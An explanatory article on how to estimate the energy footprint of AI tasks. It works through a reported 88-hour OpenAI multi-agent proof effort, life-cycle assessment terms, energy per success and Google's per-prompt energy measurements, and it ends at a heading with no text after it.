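# What the energy used by a single AI task says about AI's energy footprint

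## The 88-hour run and the question it raises

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that thousands of AI agents working together had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in about 88 hours. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had named the problem one of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for the solution to each. OpenAI's proof shows that, under the standard equations of fluid motion, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

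Commentators then tried to work out how much electricity the run had used, and what that implied about AI's energy footprint. An energy footprint is all the energy attributable to an activity within a stated boundary and period. OpenAI published no energy figure for the run. Although the run had a beginning, an end and a definite product, anyone estimating its energy use must first decide what to count.

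### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), reports that the group of agents that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 members running at the same time. They finished on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched its first agents. In the work on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce. These totals exclude the agents' attempts on other problems. Another model spent a further 17 hours, not counted in the 88, putting the proof into a form that a computer could check.

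OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives an estimate of several million from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens from all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI sells. The Navier–Stokes tokens alone would cost $6.5 million at that price, roughly in line with OpenAI's figures. Willison added that the cost structure of the internal model that did the work is unknown.

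The announcement gives no figure for electricity or power, and it does not identify the type or number of chips. OpenAI acknowledges on an undated page of its Academy site that it has not yet published energy benchmarks for models like GPT-4. Customers of AI companies have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Sustainable AI Group, which estimates the energy use of commercial models, wrote in September 2026 that token counts and costs are easy to track but energy is much harder. So outsiders have had to estimate. Tolerance.ca's *L'empreinte carbone astronomique des preuves mathématiques d'OpenAI* (2026) carries an abstract in which the computer scientist Victor Charpenay puts the proof's carbon footprint on the order of 1,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, though he concedes that a precise estimate is difficult.

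### From hours to watt-hours

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours. A kilowatt is a thousand watts and a megawatt (MW) is a million, and the same prefixes apply to watt-hours.

Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, describes a server with eight AI chips. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts at full load, so the eight draw 11.2 kilowatts, and the other components bring the total to 12.7 by adding about 1.5. At full load, the server uses 12.7 kilowatt-hours in one hour and about 1,120 in 88 hours. According to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, the average American household uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours in a year, so the server uses a little more than a tenth of that in 88 hours.

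OpenAI used far more than one server, and nobody outside the company knows how many. The energy of the run is its average power multiplied by 88 hours, but only the duration is public. At an average of 1 MW, the run would have used 88 megawatt-hours, roughly what eight American households use in a year. At 30 MW, it would have used 2,640 megawatt-hours, the annual use of about 250 households. Both power levels are illustrations rather than estimates, and both are compatible with everything OpenAI said about how long the run took. Before any allowance for cooling, 1 MW would power about 80 of Wickham's servers at full load, and 30 MW would power about 2,400.

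The number of agents isn't enough to calculate the energy used either. An agent is a process, and a server can generate text for many processes at once, so 10,000 agents could occupy many more chips than another 10,000 that run a smaller model or spend their time waiting for a program to finish. OpenAI also did not say that 10,000 agents worked for the whole 88 hours. It moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes partway through, after an early success on a related question, so the power drawn for Navier–Stokes probably rose during the run. If so, multiplying the power drawn at the busiest moment by 88 hours would overstate the total energy.

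### What the computers were doing

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Training is the computation that sets the model's parameters, the very large collection of numbers that determines its output. Inference is the computation done each time someone uses the trained model, and the amount grows with the number of tokens the model reads and writes.

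Companies usually train a model before using it, but here the two overlapped. OpenAI had been training the internal model since 28 August and was still training it when it announced the proof. During the run, OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version. The 130 billion tokens therefore count only inference, not the training that was improving the model at the same time on other computers, or perhaps on some of the same ones.

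A reasoning model is a language model that writes long intermediate working before it answers. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using tools and messages to carry out a task with many steps. OpenAI's agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and write to other agents in their group. The 130 billion tokens work out to about 48,000 for each of the 2.7 million messages, the length of a short book. Unless the messages were extraordinarily long, most of the text was intermediate working that no other agent received.

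Most public energy figures describe much shorter tasks than this. Epoch AI estimated the energy of an ordinary ChatGPT question in the same way, by multiplying power by time. It assumed one second of work on one chip, with a peak draw of 1,500 watts including the chip's share of the server and the building, and an average draw of 70% of that peak. That gives 1,050 watt-seconds, or about 0.3 watt-hours. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, compares that estimate with two company figures: 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and 0.24 for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini. The three figures agree well, but they all describe a short exchange with a chatbot, and Epoch AI's estimate is for GPT-4o, a model several generations old. They are a poor guide to the energy used by an agent that works for days, and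 the 88-hour run is an equally poor guide to the energy used by a simple question.

### Terms from life-cycle assessment

Other industries have already addressed this kind of accounting problem with life-cycle assessment, a method for adding up a product's environmental burden from raw materials to disposal. The International Organization for Standardization sets out the method's principles and framework in ISO 14040 and its detailed requirements in ISO 14044. Three of the method's terms are useful for AI and can be explained with a carton of milk.

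The functional unit is what an analyst assigns the energy to. For milk, the obvious choice is one litre, but an analyst who cares about nutrition might choose a hundred grams of protein instead. That choice could change the result of a comparison between milk and an oat drink.

The system boundary determines which processes count. One study of milk might stop at the farm gate. Another might also include the dairy, the lorry, the home refrigerator and the disposal of the carton. The second study will report more energy per litre for the same milk, and someone who compares the two numbers will wrongly conclude that one farm is worse than the other.

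Allocation is the rule for dividing a shared input among the things that benefit from it. For example, the feed a dairy cow eats produces both milk and, eventually, meat. Dividing the feed by weight assigns nearly all of it to the milk, since a cow produces tonnes of milk but only a few hundred kilograms of meat. Dividing by revenue assigns more to the meat, because a kilogram of beef sells for more than a kilogram of milk. ISO 14044 advises analysts to avoid allocation where they can, for example by splitting a process into parts that each serve only one product. Where they can't, they should try physical relationships between the products before something like price. This order helps, but two competent analysts can follow it and still disagree.

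All three choices arise for the 88-hour run. The functional unit might be one accepted proof or one million tokens. If the run had averaged 30 MW, it would have used 2,640 megawatt-hours per proof, or about 20 kilowatt-hours per million output tokens. Both figures measure the same electricity, although the first sounds enormous and the second modest.

Published estimates differ in what they count. Wickham wanted to measure the impact of one additional token, so he left out training the model and manufacturing the chips. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* counts electricity for the chips, the rest of the server, idle capacity, cooling and power distribution, as well as emissions from making the hardware and building the data centre. Either approach can be right for its purpose, but comparing results across them can mislead. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of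 energy* describes a social media post that compared a chatbot with a flight in this way. The chatbot's figure came from a tool that counts raw materials, transport, use and disposal. The flight's figure covered only burning the fuel, not building the plane or transporting the fuel, which made the flight's impact look smaller by comparison.

Allocation is the hardest of the three for AI because many tasks share so much of the energy use. OpenAI did not train its internal model only to solve Navier–Stokes. If the company later sells the model or builds on it, millions of other tasks will benefit from the same training, and the share of training energy an analyst assigns to the proof will depend on how many there are.

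### Three uses of the same number

Someone who asks how much energy the run used may want to know about this task alone, which model or method is more efficient, or how much energy AI uses in total. A figure that answers one of these questions well may be useless for another.

To measure the energy used by the task, we can take the total for this run under the conditions in which it took place. That total needn't be typical or compared with other models. People have made such estimates before. In December 2024, matejbabis's *OpenAI o3* used published benchmark results to estimate that a single high-performance run of o3, an early OpenAI reasoning model, produced about 635 kilograms of CO2. That figure may be fair for that run, given the assumptions made about chips and electricity prices, but it shouldn't be applied to every question that customers later put to o3, because the run used an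 expensive setting.

Judging efficiency requires comparing at least two systems on the same work. The CLEER dashboard gives every model the same number of tokens to process, so the results mostly reflect energy per token rather than how much each model tends to write. This is sensible, but a buyer may care more about the energy needed to finish a job. Suppose one model uses 1 watt-hour per thousand tokens and needs 10,000 tokens to finish a job, while another uses 2 watt-hours per thousand and needs only 3,000. The first is twice as efficient per token, but it uses 10 watt-hours for the job, compared with 6 for the second.

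There is no such comparison for the 88-hour run. OpenAI reported that nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem about fluids in about 50 hours, or about 5,000 hours of agent time. Navier–Stokes could have taken as many as 880,000 hours of agent time, if all 10,000 agents worked throughout. But the problems were different and OpenAI chose how many agents to put on each, so we can learn little about the model's efficiency from the ratio.

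Estimating AI's total energy use from a per-task figure also requires the number of tasks and the mix of small and large ones, and companies publish little about either. Adolf criticises estimates that start from a single query on a mostly idle server and scale the result up to a billion people. Another approach starts from spending instead of tasks. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) takes the roughly $8 billion that OpenAI spent on running data centres to answer queries, assumes that a quarter of it paid for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and arrives at 20 terawatt-hours (20 million megawatt-hours), about 0.5% of American electricity demand. The quarter is a guess, and the total changes in proportion to it. If electricity were a tenth of the cost, the total would be 8 terawatt-hours.

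At 30 MW, the 88-hour run would use about 1/3,000 of the lower total of 8 terawatt-hours, or 1/7,600 of the higher total of 20 terawatt-hours. Neither total includes the run, because the $8 billion is the cost of answering customers' queries and the search for the proof was OpenAI's own research.

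## What counts as one task

Before dividing the electricity used in the 88-hour run by a functional unit, an analyst has to specify what the unit is, how much of it there is and what standard it must meet. For example, "one answer" is incomplete as a unit until the analyst specifies whether wrong answers count. For AI, the main candidates are a prompt, a million tokens, an attempt, a successful result and a checked result. Prompts and tokens are easy to count, but people usually want to know about results, which are harder to count.

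### From prompts to checked results

The figures of about 0.3 watt-hours for a chatbot are per prompt. That unit works tolerably well for chatbots because most exchanges are short. In the 88-hour run, OpenAI prompted whole groups of agents, including one of about 10,000, and it hasn't published the number of prompts. Energy per prompt would therefore depend mainly on how OpenAI organised the work. If it had instructed each agent separately, the figure would have been thousands of times smaller for the same total electricity.

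Companies already count tokens because they charge by them, and a million tokens is a good unit for comparing two chips that run the same model. But this unit doesn't measure what the tokens achieve. The work on Navier–Stokes comes to 130,000 units of a million output tokens each, and the count would have been the same if the agents had found nothing.

An attempt is one try at a problem, ending when the model succeeds or reaches a limit. The limit has to be part of the definition because it determines how much a failure costs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. They capped each attempt at $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Nearly all the failures reached the spending limit, so a limit of $600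 would have made them about twice as expensive without making the models any worse. OpenAI has described no such limit for its own run. It is also unclear whether an attempt in that run means the work of one agent, one group of agents or all of them.

Most people who ask how much energy it takes to solve a problem are thinking of a successful result. A checked result also includes the work of confirming that the solution is right. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image-editing models, counts this work by adding 20 seconds of human inspection to every attempt. At $50 an hour, the inspection adds about 28 cents per attempt to the model's fee.

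A computer can do much of the work of checking a mathematical proof if someone first writes the proof in a language such as Lean, which spells out every step. Writing the Lean version can take more work than finding the proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean. The 18-page proof could cite a deep theorem, but the Lean version had to derive it from first principles.

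### What each choice takes in

OpenAI's account of the 88-hour run covers several kinds of work, and the choice of unit determines which of them belong in the total.

| Work | What OpenAI disclosed | When to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on Navier–Stokes | 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens | Always |
| Agents on other problems | 2.2 million messages and about 170 billion output tokens | If a success must carry the cost of failures on other problems |
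| Warm-up on the Euler equations | Nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours | If the unit is a result, since the warm-up fed into the proof |
| Merging the groups' findings | The tool used, but no amount | If the unit is a result |
| Formal checking in Lean | 17 hours of work by GPT-6 Astra | If the unit is a checked result |
| Input tokens and tool use | No amounts | Always |

According to OpenAI's figures, Navier–Stokes accounted for about 43% of the output tokens across all the problems, but 55% of the messages. Splitting the total energy in proportion to messages rather than tokens would therefore assign Navier–Stokes over a quarter more energy. Tokens are the better guide, because the agents wrote about 77,000 tokens per message on the other problems and only 48,000 on Navier–Stokes.

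The warm-up was an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Solving it led OpenAI to move more agents to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. The warm-up was small, with only about 100 agents, but it took about 50 of the 88 hours, so the enlarged Navier–Stokes effort can have lasted no more than about 38 hours. OpenAI also tried other easier problems, without knowing in advance which would be useful, so counting only Euler leaves out the warm-ups that didn't work.

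It's also hard to separate the group that found the proof from the groups that didn't. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and then put them into new prompts. The successful group had this help, so its token count, if OpenAI published it, would leave out work that its proof may have depended on.

The missing input tokens could matter a great deal. The agents read stored web pages and one another's messages, and a model has to process a message again for every agent that reads it. If each of the 2.7 million messages reached ten agents, models would have had to process messages 27 million times. The agents also ran code, which uses electricity without producing any tokens.

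An analyst could go back further and include work done outside OpenAI. According to Willison (2026), the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, using Codex and Anthropic's Claude extensively. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that it later traced to them, though it says neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release. Few people would add a year of someone else's computing to the 88-hour run, but the rumours gave OpenAI a reason to think an expensive attempt might succeed, which a team that hadn't heard them would have lacked.

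### Energy per success

If attempts sometimes fail, the energy needed for a success is

energy per success = E(attempt) / p

where E(attempt) is the average energy of one attempt and p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Suppose an attempt uses 10 kilowatt-hours and succeeds one time in five. A hundred attempts use 1,000 kilowatt-hours and produce about 20 successes, or 50 kilowatt-hours each. The successful attempt accounts for 10 of those, and the four failures that go with it on average account for the other 40. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) applies the same formula to money. If a model never succeeds, p is zero and the cost of a success is infinite.

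The energy used per checked success depends on how many attempts need checking. In the example, if checking takes 5 kilowatt-hours and every attempt needs it, each checked success takes (10 + 5) / 0.2, or 75 kilowatt-hours. If only the successful attempt needs checking, the total is 10 / 0.2 + 5, or 55 kilowatt-hours. OpenAI's 17 hours of Lean work look more like the second case.

The average in the formula has to include failed attempts. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, gives a hypothetical example in which an attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding at a cost of $1, a 10% chance of succeeding at a cost of $100 and a 10% chance of failing at a cost of $100. The successful attempts cost $12 on average. With failures included, the cost per success is about $23.

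In the same example, running two attempts at once and stopping both at the first proof reduces the cost per success, failures included, to about $10, because one of the two is very likely to succeed quickly. So using 10,000 agents was not necessarily wasteful. The saving depends on a good chance of early success, though, and there may not have been one for a problem that had been open for about 90 years.

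The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same. *The Retry Tax* (2026) examines what happens when a model retries a whole list of problems and the easier ones drop out as it solves them. For example, suppose a model has a 0.8 probability of solving each of 50 problems on a given attempt and can never solve another 50. In the first round, it attempts all 100 and solves 40, at 2.5 attempts per success. In the second, it attempts the remaining 60, of which only 10 are solvable, and solves 8, at 7.5 attempts per success. An estimate of the energy needed for these further successes based on the first round would be too low by a factor of three.

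Adamczewski and Bloom's results show how much the success rate p can vary between real problems. In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, GPT-6 Astra solved one problem six times out of six and another four times out of four, but solved two others only once in three tries. It never solved 63 of the 68. At $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3%, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution in the original test at roughly $10,000, although the two successful attempts cost $218 and $247.

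Even that $10,000 understates the computing behind the test. GPT-6 Astra's prices weren't public yet, so the researchers tracked its spending using a cheaper model's prices. The attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the scores, which is fair for a benchmark but doesn't change how much electricity the attempts used.

We don't know p for the 88-hour run, because OpenAI has reported only one effort, which worked. If the same effort would have worked only half the time, the expected energy per success would be double the energy of the run. We also can't treat each agent as a separate attempt, because the agents shared their findings. The energy spent on the warm-up presumably raised p for the later work by producing the Euler solution.

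### Do failures belong to the success?

The argument for counting failed attempts is that nobody can get the successes without them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, Senén Barro, who directs a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, compares AI results with a lottery. Someone who wins 20,000 euros with a 20-euro ticket has done very well, but less well if he bought 5,000 euros' worth of tickets. Barro adds that failures raise the cost of obtaining a proof but don't reduce its value.

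This seems right for the failures on Navier–Stokes itself. OpenAI gave some groups the versions of the problem that would show fluids always stay smooth, and others the versions that would show a breakdown. Either outcome would have settled the prize problem, and OpenAI didn't know which to expect, so the work on smoothness was part of finding the answer.

It's less clear for the other problems. An agent that worked for two days on P versus NP, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, wasn't trying to solve Navier–Stokes. OpenAI launched the effort to evaluate a new model, and its researchers learn something about the model when it fails. The agents may also have found partial results that someone will use later. On this view, the other 170 billion tokens went to separate experiments with their own value, and counting them toward Navier–Stokes would be like attributing a hospital's whole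 research budget to the one trial that produced a drug.

OpenAI didn't keep the experiments separate, which weakens this objection. It started on many problems and moved its resources to those where the agents were making progress, so the early work helped it decide which problems to pursue.

What counts as one task depends on the purpose of the estimate. An estimate of the energy that went into this proof should start with the 130 billion tokens and add the warm-up, if it isn't already included. An estimate for running a similar system on a list of famous problems should start with the full 300 billion, which is 2.3 times as much. The second estimate also has to account for the Euler problem, which the same effort solved. An average of 150 billion tokens per result would be very misleading, though, because the two problems differ so much in size.

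A factor of 2.3 is small for this field. The computing for all of Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts cost over $220,000. The 14 attempts that produced a solution account for about $4,600 of that, so including the failures multiplies the cost by almost 50. OpenAI's total includes failures from only one effort, and we know about that effort because it succeeded.

### Announced results are not a sample

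Tao (2026), a Fields Medalist, complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that in the public evidence on AI and mathematics "successes are announced and failures are not". The number of attempts and the computing used often go undisclosed too. Tao had earlier described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom say that announced solutions give the numerator of a success rate without the denominator.

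Selective reporting distorts energy estimates in two directions. Leaving out failures makes success appear to take less energy than it does. But companies also announce the results that will impress people, and these may come from unusually large efforts. The 88-hour run made the news because it solved a Millennium problem, and almost nothing else people do with AI involves 10,000 agents. The run's energy use could be too low an estimate for solving such a problem and far too high for an ordinary task.

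According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems on 6 October. To calculate the energy per success, we would need to know the total energy the models used, including on problems they tried and failed to solve, and divide it by 372.

A better approach is to choose the problems first and report every outcome. Adamczewski and Bloom did this, and so did the First Proof project, which Tao describes. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online, and the organisers tested four AI systems on them. Expert referees passed at least one solution for seven of the ten. Computing costs were tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, including the three that no system solved. But these problems had known solutions, so the costs don't apply to famous open problems.

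### Two much cheaper results

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For nearly 80 years, most mathematicians had believed that a square grid was close to the best arrangement, but the model found a better one. The 18-page proof later took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalize.

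EPRINC's *LLM Solves 80 Year Old Math Problem* (2026) reports that the work took about 32 hours of computing and cost roughly $1,000. These widely circulated figures don't come from OpenAI, whose announcement gives neither a duration nor a cost. The Donut (2026) attributes them to a former researcher's "back-of-the-envelope math".

When OpenAI later measured the success rate, the model solved the problem only about half the time even with the largest token budget, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. If an attempt at that budget cost $1,000, a success would cost about $2,000. That figure excludes the cost of attempting other problems. On the OpenAI Podcast's *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, one of the researchers explains that they had tested their models on a selected subset of Erdős problems. OpenAI measured the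 50% rate on a problem it already knew the model could solve, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the model would solve another.

The second case is a set of ten results from the summer. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That is an average of $200 each, for problems that had seen no progress on the main result in at least a decade. Willison (2026) read the $2,000 as the price of each solution, but OpenAI's wording gives it as the total. He also noticed that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. The $2,000 covers only the search for solutions. It excludes the later work, in which people used the model to prepare the manuscripts and the model then wrote the Lean proofs.

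OpenAI calculated the $2,000 using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, although an early version of Astra did the work. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the same tokens cost nearly twice as much at Astra's own prices, which would bring the total close to $4,000. The electricity would be the same either way, so dollar figures are only a rough guide to energy.

The differences between these cases are far larger than that. At Astra's public price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, which is 6,500 times the estimate for the unit-distance problem and more than 30,000 times the average for the ten. The durations don't reflect this gap, since 88 hours is less than three times 32. Even a single problem doesn't have a fixed cost. GPT-6 Astra solved one of Adamczewski and Bloom's problems six times, at costs from $47 to $271. There is therefore no typical amount of energy for "solving a hard maths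 problem", and an estimate for the 88-hour run can't be used as one.

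## Which equipment is counted when a model runs

Even after an analyst has defined the task, its energy figure depends on which equipment they count. The chips that generate text need a host computer, cooling, a network and some spare capacity for busy periods. Published figures for inference differ in which of these they include, and the choice can roughly double the result for the same prompt.

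### From the chip to the building

Most of the equipment fits into one formula:

energy = (chips + host + idle share) × PUE

The chips are accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of a model's arithmetic. Google also designs its own accelerators. The host is the ordinary processor and memory that pass data to the accelerators and collect the results. The idle share is the task's portion of the electricity that machines use while they wait for work. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Multiplying the computers' energy by PUE adds the energy used for cooling and the energy lost in converting and distributing power.

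Suppose the chips use 100 watt-hours on a job, the host uses 40, and the job's share of idle electricity is 10, so the computers use 150 in all. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and power losses add another 30. The building then uses 180 watt-hours for a job that someone measuring only the chips would report as 100.

PUE differs a lot between companies. Google's is 1.09, which means 0.09 watt-hours of overhead for each watt-hour of computing (Brandt, 2026, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*). The average in a 2025 Uptime Institute survey of data centres was 1.54. Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, says the company uses 83% less overhead energy than the industry average. That is correct, but the saving in total electricity is smaller, because a data centre with a PUE of 1.09 uses 29% less than one at 1.54 for the same computing.

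A data centre with a low PUE can also still waste a lot of energy. If a site's computers use 100 megawatt-hours and the overhead is 20, its PUE is 1.2. Suppose the operator then switches off idle servers that were using 20 megawatt-hours, and the overhead falls to 18. Total use drops from 120 to 98, but the PUE rises to about 1.23 because the idle servers' energy had counted as computing. The formula therefore needs a separate term for idle servers.

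### The cost of waiting

An analyst has to divide the electricity that servers use while idle among the tasks they perform, because it doesn't belong to any particular task. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a server that draws 11.3 kilowatts at its peak and 2.7 when idle. If demand swings between 50% and 100% of capacity over the day and averages 75%, the server does 75% of the work it could do at full capacity but uses 81% of the electricity it would use there. Each query therefore takes 8% more energy than it would on a fully busy server. Under the same assumptions, an average load of 25% raises the energy per query by 72%.

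A chip with a model loaded can also draw a lot of power while idle. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power of 756 GPUs in an academic cluster every second for 31 days. In one job, a GPU drew about 110 watts during pauses and about 35 watts after the program ended. Across the cluster, such pauses accounted for 10.7% of the energy GPUs used while running programs, and the share rose to 48% in long-lived jobs that served models to users.

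Lei and colleagues also replayed public records of when requests had arrived at commercial AI services. Pauses accounted for 7% to 65% of the energy, depending on the record. These replays used one small model on one type of GPU and kept the number of machines fixed, so a large company that moves machines between jobs could have a much smaller idle share. But the range is too wide to assume that share is small.

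*The Model Parking Tax* (2026) puts the power wasted by keeping a model loaded at about 430 watts for a server with eight GPUs, if the waste adds up chip by chip. That is a little over 3% of the 12.7 kilowatts that Wickham's server draws at full load. The percentage is modest for a busy server but grows quickly when requests are few.

### What Google measured

The most complete public measurement is in Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers metered the machines that answered text prompts in the Gemini app. They listed every language model behind the app, including those that route prompts and rank answers, and matched the models to the machines that ran them. They took readings from the machines' power supplies and tracked how long each machine was idle. To get the energy per prompt, they divided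 each model's energy use over a day or more by its number of prompts.

For May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours.

| Equipment | Watt-hours added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Host processor and memory | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Cooling and power losses | 0.02 | 0.24 |

In the formula, this is (0.14 + 0.06 + 0.02) × 1.09 = 0.24. Google's idle share is much smaller than in most of Lei's serving tests, but the two teams defined idle differently. Google counted machines held in reserve and machines switching between jobs. Lei and colleagues counted pauses of at least five seconds within a running job, some of which Google may have recorded as active time. Google metered all the power, so its total would be the same under either definition.

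Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a much lower figure, 0.10 watt-hours, using a method meant to resemble earlier studies that ran a model on a few busy chips. The equipment left out explains only part of the gap between 0.10 and 0.24, because the narrower method also used readings only from the most efficient 10% of data centres. Across all of Google's data centres, the chips alone used 0.14 watt-hours. Counting the omitted equipment therefore multiplies the figure by about 1.7, and including the less efficient sites multiplies it by another 1.4.

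The factor of 1.7 is useful because many researchers can measure only the chips and must estimate the total, but it may be too low for other companies. MIT Technology Review had previously doubled the chips' energy to allow for everything else. Lei and colleagues cite an estimate that chips account for roughly 41% of the power in AI clusters, which would imply a factor of 2.4. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also puts the chips' share at less than half and attributes much of the rest to cooling. At Google, by contrast, the host uses about three times as much energy as cooling and power losses combined.

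### Networks and the user's device

Google's boundary leaves out the networks that carry a prompt to the data centre and the answer back, because Google doesn't control all of them. It also leaves out the network inside the data centre, which Elsworth and colleagues estimate to be negligible for a text prompt. Oviedo and colleagues more cautiously assume 10% of the computing equipment's peak power, rounding up from about 8% for network switches in a reference design from the chip maker Nvidia. Adding 10% to Google's figure would raise it from 0.24 to about 0.26 watt-hours. PUE doesn't cover the switches' power, because they count as computing equipment rather than overhead.

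For short text prompts, this correction is minor. The Decoder points out that longer requests and those with images or other media put more load on the links between chips, so the missing energy would matter more for those requests.

Google also doesn't count the user's phone or laptop. A laptop that draws 20 watts uses a third of a watt-hour in one minute, so reading an answer can take more electricity than generating it. Someone comparing two chatbots can ignore the laptop, because it would be on in both cases, but someone comparing a chatbot with a printed encyclopedia probably needs to count it.

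Sometimes the user's own device runs the model, so there is no data centre to count. Adolf calculates that a 500-token answer from a mid-sized model on a new Mac Studio takes about 2 watt-hours at most. That is about eight times Google's figure, even though the desktop needs no reserve machines or cooling plant. A data centre can serve many users each time it reads the model's parameters from memory, whereas a desktop does the whole read for one person.

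### Objections to the Google figure

Critics have objected most to Google's use of a median. The median describes a typical prompt, but a few long prompts can account for a large part of the total energy use. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a prompt with 100,000 tokens of input, about 200 pages, would take almost 40 watt-hours on GPT-4o, about as much as 130 ordinary questions at 0.3 watt-hours each.

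Elsworth and colleagues chose the median for this reason. They found that a small number of prompts used a disproportionate amount of energy and that these outliers varied a lot over time, so the mean would be a poor guide to a typical user's energy use. The median is a good choice for telling someone how much energy an ordinary question uses, but calculating Google's total from the number of prompts requires the mean, which Google hasn't published.

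The mean energy per query could be much higher than the median. Oviedo and colleagues simulated ordinary queries to large models and got a median of 0.31 watt-hours. Their total for a billion such queries was 0.73 gigawatt-hours, a mean of 0.73 watt-hours each. Part of the difference arises because they multiplied the total by 1.31 to account for uneven demand, spare servers and networks. Without that factor, the mean is still about 0.56 watt-hours, or 1.8 times the median. When they made 10% of the queries long ones, of the kind that reasoning models handle, the total rose to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, but the median would be only slightly higher.

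Google's median is also unusual because it is based on a ranking of models rather than individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Suppose three models serve 40%, 30% and 30% of prompts and use an average of 0.1, 0.24 and 3 watt-hours per prompt. The second model serves the middle prompt, so the reported median is 0.24 watt-hours, while the mean is about 1. If the third model's energy use doubled, the mean would rise to about 1.9, but the median would stay at 0.24.

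The figure also covers only text prompts in one app, so it leaves out image and video generation and most work by agents. Google never presented it as covering more than that, but leaving out agents matters because Sustainable AI Group estimates that a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model.

The figure also excludes training, which Elsworth and colleagues leave to future work. Their boundary is reasonable for measuring the energy used to serve a model, but it leaves out some of the energy that went into an answer.

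Finally, critics object that Google's carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt uses an emissions rate that credits the company for the clean energy it buys. This rate was 94 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, compared with 345 for the grids that supply its data centres. Google's method follows an established accounting standard, and the paper gives both rates, so readers can recalculate the emissions. Using the higher rate would multiply the emissions from electricity by 3.7 but wouldn't change the energy figure of 0.24 watt-hours.

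### The 33-fold fall

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. This implies a starting point of about 8 watt-hours, well above the 3 watt-hours that Alex de Vries estimated for a ChatGPT prompt in 2023, which many people now cite as an exaggeration. The two numbers concern different products, but Google's earlier energy use suggests that a high estimate wasn't absurd at the time.

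Some of the fall may be due to a different model serving the middle prompt. In the example with three models, if the company moved 15% of prompts from the second model to the first, the first would serve 55% and the median would drop from 0.24 to 0.1 without any model becoming more efficient. The mean would hardly change. Google developed smaller models for the app by training them to imitate larger ones, and sending a prompt to a smaller model saves energy if the answer is good enough. But the saving on the median prompt may not apply to other prompts.

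The same rate of improvement may not have continued or applied elsewhere. Sustainable AI Group found no meaningful relationship between the release dates of leading models and their estimated energy use. Google describes the comparison as a point-in-time analysis and warns that the figure may change with new models and user behaviour.

### Sam Altman's 0.34 watt-hours

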